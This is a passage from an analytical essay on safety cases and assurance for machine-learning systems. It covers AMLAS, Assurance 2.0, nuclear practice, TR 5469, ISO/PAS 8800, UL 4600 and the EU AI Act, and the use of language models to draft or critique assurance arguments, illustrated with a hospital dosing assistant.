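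AMLAS developers write requirements for four properties of the data. For the dosing assistant, these might be:

- relevance: the notes concern children and resemble those written in this hospital
- completeness: the examples include every weight range and every condition that changes the dose
- accuracy: the dose attached to each note is correct
- balance: no important group, such as infants with kidney disease, has too few examples

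This is far more useful to an auditor than a count of examples. In the logic puzzle experiment, the labels were accurate, but puzzles with 80 rules nearly always had the answer "true". An auditor would have found this imbalance by comparing the answers across rule counts, but would first have had to suspect that the number of rules mattered. Even then, the model could have used some other feature that nobody had thought to balance.

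AMLAS has a separate stage for verifying the trained model, using data withheld from the model's developers. Even York's detailed method for justifying data does not support certifying the data alone.

Habli and colleagues' BIG argument (for "balanced, integrated and grounded") places AMLAS within a larger safety case. It combines four arguments, which cover the ethics of using the system, the safety of the whole system, models trained for a specific purpose, and general-purpose models. One example is a learned system that recommends treatment for sepsis. The system must not recommend a drug that raises blood pressure to a patient whose pressure is already high, and this clinical requirement becomes a penalty in the model's training. The safety case has to link the requirement to the penalty so that a reviewer can check whether the penalty addresses the clinical danger.

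### Confidence in the whole system

Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that the argument about the learned model can ever provide much assurance. In their view, high confidence in a critical component requires near-complete understanding of how it works, which is infeasible for a trained network. They would rather surround the network with simpler, well-understood components and rely on those.

In conventional assurance, engineers must show that the specification meets the requirements, that the implementation meets the specification, and that anything in the implementation that does not come from the requirements is harmless. For example, if a program needs three functions from a software library but includes the whole library, engineers can list the unused functions and isolate them. A dosing assistant built on a large language model also contains a great deal that does not come from the dosing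 requirements, but nobody can list it.

This understanding also affects how much engineers can conclude from a test. Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that after n hours without a failure, and with no other information, the chance of another n hours without one is about even. If conventional assurance has already made engineers 95% confident that the system contains no dangerous faults, another 10n hours without a failure are likely after the same test. Engineers who need confidence in 100,000 hours of operation during the first year can then test for only 10,000 hours, and use the first year's experience to justify the second. Systems with learned components may not get this tenfold gain, because the conventional methods that would justify 95% confidence do not work on them.

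In Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for writing assurance cases, the argument should be indefeasible, which means that no credible new information should be able to overturn its conclusion. Developers have to look for such information, called defeaters, and record how they dealt with each one. For example, the network may have learned a shortcut from the kidney clinic's notes. More tests can make this defeater less likely but can hardly eliminate it. If a simple program prevents the harm whatever the network has learned, the case no longer depends on whether it learned the shortcut.

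Many guards also need learned perception, as Chambers objected about cars. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this, and conclude that most systems will need some confidence in learned components as well. They suggest layers of guards, each simpler than the one before, ending in conventional components. In the dosing example, a simple program can enforce the general limit but cannot find kidney disease in free text. The hospital could require doctors to record the disease in a separate field that the program can read, but the assurance case would then depend on doctors filling in that field.

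### The two legs of a nuclear safety case

In UK nuclear practice, the justification of a computer-based system has two legs. The first, production excellence, means showing that the developers worked to a high standard at every stage from specification to commissioning. The second, independent confidence-building measures, is a separate and thorough assessment of whether the finished system is fit for purpose. Adelard expects regulators to ask for both legs for systems that contain AI, and considers both hard to provide.

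Developers usually demonstrate production excellence by following accepted standards. For machine learning, accepted practice is still developing, and Adelard warns that any written account of it may soon be out of date. Even full compliance would remove fewer faults than it does in conventional software, because a trained network has no readable design for a reviewer to compare with the specification.

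Independent assessors can analyse the ordinary code that runs a network and prove, for example, that it will not crash, but this does not establish whether the network's parameters give the right dose. Adelard thinks assessors are often limited to testing the trained model from the outside. The results of the 2026 verification competition show, however, that assessors can prove properties of some small networks with numerical inputs, such as those for aircraft collision avoidance.

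A network's failures are systematic in principle, since a fixed network normally repeats its error on the same input. But nobody can describe in advance which inputs will cause failures, so Adelard finds it more practical to treat the failures as random. This justifies using statistical evidence, subject to the limits on what testing can establish.

An audit of the training data is mainly evidence of production excellence. If a vendor offered only such an audit, the independent leg would have almost no evidence. A second team that audited the same data might find wrong labels that the first had missed, but it would find out nothing about what the network had learned from the correct ones.

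### Cases for models that change

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety cases written for aircraft or reactors fit modern AI badly. One reason is that an organisation may not own the model it uses. A hospital's assistant, for example, may run on a model that another company owns and can change without warning. The paper also points out that developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, and that there is often no agreed right answer to check its output against.

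Lee and colleagues offer templates for assurance cases, including one that ties claims to live measurements so that an update triggers a new review. Another lets developers argue that the new system is no worse than the present one when nobody can say how safe the task should be. A hospital might compare an AI assistant with its junior doctors. But the hospital may never have measured the doctors' error rate, and even if the rates were equal, the errors could differ greatly in severity. Lee and colleagues illustrate their approach with a government system for evaluating tenders, so they have yet to show how well it works where errors can injure people.

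Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, have also taken up the idea. Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their safety policies, and the UK's AI Security Institute made them a research topic in 2024. Much of this work concerns inability arguments, in which a developer argues that a model is safe to release because tests show it cannot do something dangerous, such as help with a serious cyberattack.

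Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that this work uses the term "safety case" but follows too little of the method. One published example cites evidence for the claim that a model poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, but gives no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. That argument is needed because a model that failed a set of tests might succeed with better tools or instructions.

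Their main objection is that these cases focus on the moment of release. They argue that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". AI developers should likewise start the case before training, record the hazards they considered, and keep revising the case until they retire the system.

This is sound advice, but the comparison with aircraft has a limit. An aircraft engineer can explain how a thicker part reduces the chance of a fracture. Removing texts about pathogens from the training data is also a careful decision, but the developer must still test the model to find out what it knows. A good development process therefore gives less assurance for learned systems than Feakins and colleagues imply, and more of the assurance must come from tests and outside safeguards.

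### IEC 61508 and the first guidance on AI

IEC 61508 is the general standard from which others, such as ISO 26262, derive. Its methods assume that people specify and design the software. ISO and IEC addressed this gap for AI in technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). According to the report, mature functional-safety standards do not cover AI, and some forbid its use.

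TR 5469 comes close to the claim about training data when it states that learned models "are only as good as the information used to derive the model". But the surrounding text is about which cases the data cover. Data that leave out important cases produce incorrect models, and adding more ordinary cases can make matters worse, because training then gives less weight to rare but real ones. For example, adding another million prescriptions for healthy children to a dosing assistant's training data could make the assistant more likely to overlook kidney disease.

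The report classifies AI techniques by how far existing standards can cover them, and combines these classes with levels of use based on how much the AI affects the final system. The easiest cases have a known scientific relationship between input and output, such as weight and dose, because developers can then compare a transparent and fairly complete model with the safety requirements. This agrees with the experimental evidence that the claim about data is most defensible for narrow tasks with known rules.

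IEC 61508 also ranks ways of reducing risk. Engineers should first make the design inherently safe, then add guards and protective devices, and only then rely on information for users. TR 5469 covers AI only in guards and protective devices. A hospital could sometimes remove the need for such a safeguard by stocking the medicine in vials too small to hold a dangerous dose.

### Ladkin's critique

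Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, argues that TR 5469 describes AI in a way that does not fit some real systems. TR 5469 divides an AI system into a model, which contains knowledge about the application, and an algorithm, which uses the model to produce an output such as a prediction. Ladkin compares the model to an oracle that the algorithm consults. The algorithm is ordinary software, so engineers can often assess it under IEC 61508, and the special difficulties all lie in the model.

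Ladkin's counterexample is adaptive flight control. In 1989 a DC-10 lost all its normal flight controls, and the crew steered it by varying engine thrust. NASA later fitted a similar aircraft, an MD-11, with a neural network that translated the pilot's usual control movements into changes of thrust and kept learning during flight. This network is the controller itself and sends commands to the aircraft, rather than being consulted by a conventional algorithm. Ladkin concludes that the report's guidance does not automatically apply to such systems.

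Ladkin calls it an irreconcilable difference that the controller outputs commands and not predictions, but this objection is weaker than he suggests, because he acknowledges that the report mentions predictions only as an example. The location of the learned part is a better objection, because if that part makes the control decisions, engineers cannot treat the decision-making software as conventional and limit their special measures to a store of knowledge. Ladkin adds that engineers could in theory evaluate such software statistically, but that this is controversial for safety-related software.

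A technical report is also purely informative, so nobody has to comply with it, though Ladkin notes that courts may treat it as a guide to professional practice. The planned successor, the TS 22440 series, will contain requirements. BSI, the British standards body, says the series is the work of a joint group of specialists in AI and functional safety. It was not finished in May 2026, when *Artificial intelligence*, an entry by the German standards institute DIN, still listed the part on requirements as a project.

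### What the rules demand beyond data

In 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. It supplements ISO 26262, which covers faults in electronics and software, and ISO 21448, which covers functions that are inadequate even without a fault, such as a camera that cannot see in fog (*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, 2025). *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) explains that developers start with the assurance argument and the safety requirements, then turn to the data. This order matters because developers cannot judge whether the data are complete until they have decided what the system must do.

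UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case for the whole product. It lists topics that the case must cover but does not set a required level of safety. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance on "learning assurance", the systematic work of finding and correcting errors in the learning process and showing that the trained model generalises well enough.

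The EU AI Act is law, so its requirements carry more force. Article 10 covers the data used to develop high-risk systems, and Article 15 covers the systems' accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

| Rules | Demands on data | Demands beyond data |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | None specific to training data | Specification, traceable design, and verification at each stage |
| TR 5469 (guidance only) | Preparation of data, and a link between their distribution and the hazards | Testing of the whole system, supervision, redundancy, monitoring |
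| ISO/PAS 8800 | Quality and completeness | Safety requirements, architecture, verification, evidence for an assurance argument |
| UL 4600 | An argument that the training data suit the intended use | A safety case for the whole product, independent assessment, feedback from service |
| EASA guidance | Requirements for data, and checks that they are complete and representative | Verification of the training process, the trained model and its final implementation |
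| EU AI Act | Article 10: relevant and representative data, as complete and free of errors as possible | Article 15: suitable accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life, and protection against attack |

None of these documents lets a developer certify the data instead of examining the model or the system. Article 10 requires data to be free of errors and complete only "to the best extent possible" for the intended purpose, and a system trained on such data must still satisfy Article 15.

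These further demands are technically justified because the order of the training examples alone can change a network's behaviour, as Ladkin (2022) also reports in *ISO/IEC DTR 5469 out for review*. One certificate for the data would therefore cover networks that behave differently, including any dangerous ones.

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas of use, such as critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. Articles 10 and 15 mostly do not apply to cars and civil aircraft, because the Act leaves the corresponding requirements to the laws on those vehicles.

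Supporting standards are also unfinished. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) was a draft open for comments in May. The same month, a United Nations group on vehicle rules produced a first draft on AI in safety systems, which covers risks from poor documentation and a badly defined intended use (GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

ISO's *Medical devices* (2026) gives guidance on managing the risks of machine learning in medical devices, but it excludes devices that use large language models or other generative AI. A hospital's dosing assistant that reads free-text notes would probably be excluded.

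### Persuasive cases with weak evidence

In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the people responsible for the case had already assumed the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown for 30 years. Habli and colleagues cite the accident as a warning that a safety case can become a bureaucratic exercise that does little for safety.

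The danger is greater with AI, because a polished argument can distract readers from a component that nobody understands. Feakins and colleagues report a related criticism by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases harm people's reasoning and developers should focus on collecting evidence. Someone who has to argue that a system is safe has a motive to look for favourable evidence and stop once they have enough.

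The search for defeaters in Assurance 2.0 is meant to counter this. For example, a critic might challenge the claim that the dosing assistant overlooks kidney disease in at most 1% of notes by asking whether one doctor wrote all 300 test notes, whether the developers had seen any of them, and whether the vendor has changed the model since the test. The hospital can answer each question, and an unfavourable answer would defeat the claim. In a related method, eliminative argumentation, confidence grows as developers remove specific reasons for doubt, so a case with few recorded doubts looks unexamined.

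People are poor at doubting their own work, so the search for defeaters needs outside reviewers. The nuclear industry's independent leg and the assessment under UL 4600 both provide them. Independence helps only if the reviewers can see the test data and the failures, have enough time, and do not depend on the developer for their next contract. Reviewers can also share the developers' blind spots. If neither group has heard of a particular drug interaction, neither will list it as a defeater.

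It is uncertain whether safety cases make systems safer. Habli and colleagues, who advocate them, acknowledge that robust evidence is lacking and that industries have adopted them because they seem sensible. Greenblatt's alternative still requires an argument, because three hundred correct answers do not determine whether a hospital should use the assistant. Someone has to reason from the results to the decision, and writing that reasoning down at least lets others challenge it.

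### Language models as authors of safety arguments

Safety cases take a lot of work, so engineers have begun to use language models to write and criticise them. This brings the problem of plausible but invalid reasoning into the document meant to guard against it. A generated argument can have claims and evidence in the right places and still be incoherent or lack a link to critical evidence.

In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Lehman (2025) of NASA investigated whether any scientific evidence supported the enthusiasm for such uses. They were responding partly to a US Federal Aviation Administration roadmap that suggested AI could automatically generate certification documents. The evidence they sought would have to come from measuring how often generated arguments contain serious faults and how often reviewers notice them. Comparing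 style or format would not be enough, since language models are good at both.

Seldon (2025), in *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models*, compared hazard analyses and safety requirements written by language models with those of experienced engineers. She judged the models promising as a supplement to human expertise in documentation and passing on knowledge.

Having a model write assurance cases might remove part of their value, even if the cases were faultless. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, suggests that the struggle of writing them may be only an obstacle, so automation would save effort, or it may help people produce good cases by forcing them to understand the system. For example, a hospital team that tries to write down why pharmacists will catch the assistant's errors may discover that it has no evidence for this. The team may miss that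 gap if it is given a finished paragraph instead.

Using a model as a critic avoids some of these problems. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) proposes having a language model suggest defeaters, because doing this by hand is slow and error-prone. GPT-4 Turbo is long out of date, but it is still sensible to have a model suggest defeaters and people check them. If the model suggests that the 300 notes all came from one doctor, the hospital can look at the notes, and a bad suggestion wastes only a few minutes. The hospital learns very little if the model suggests nothing, because it may have missed the same weakness as the team.
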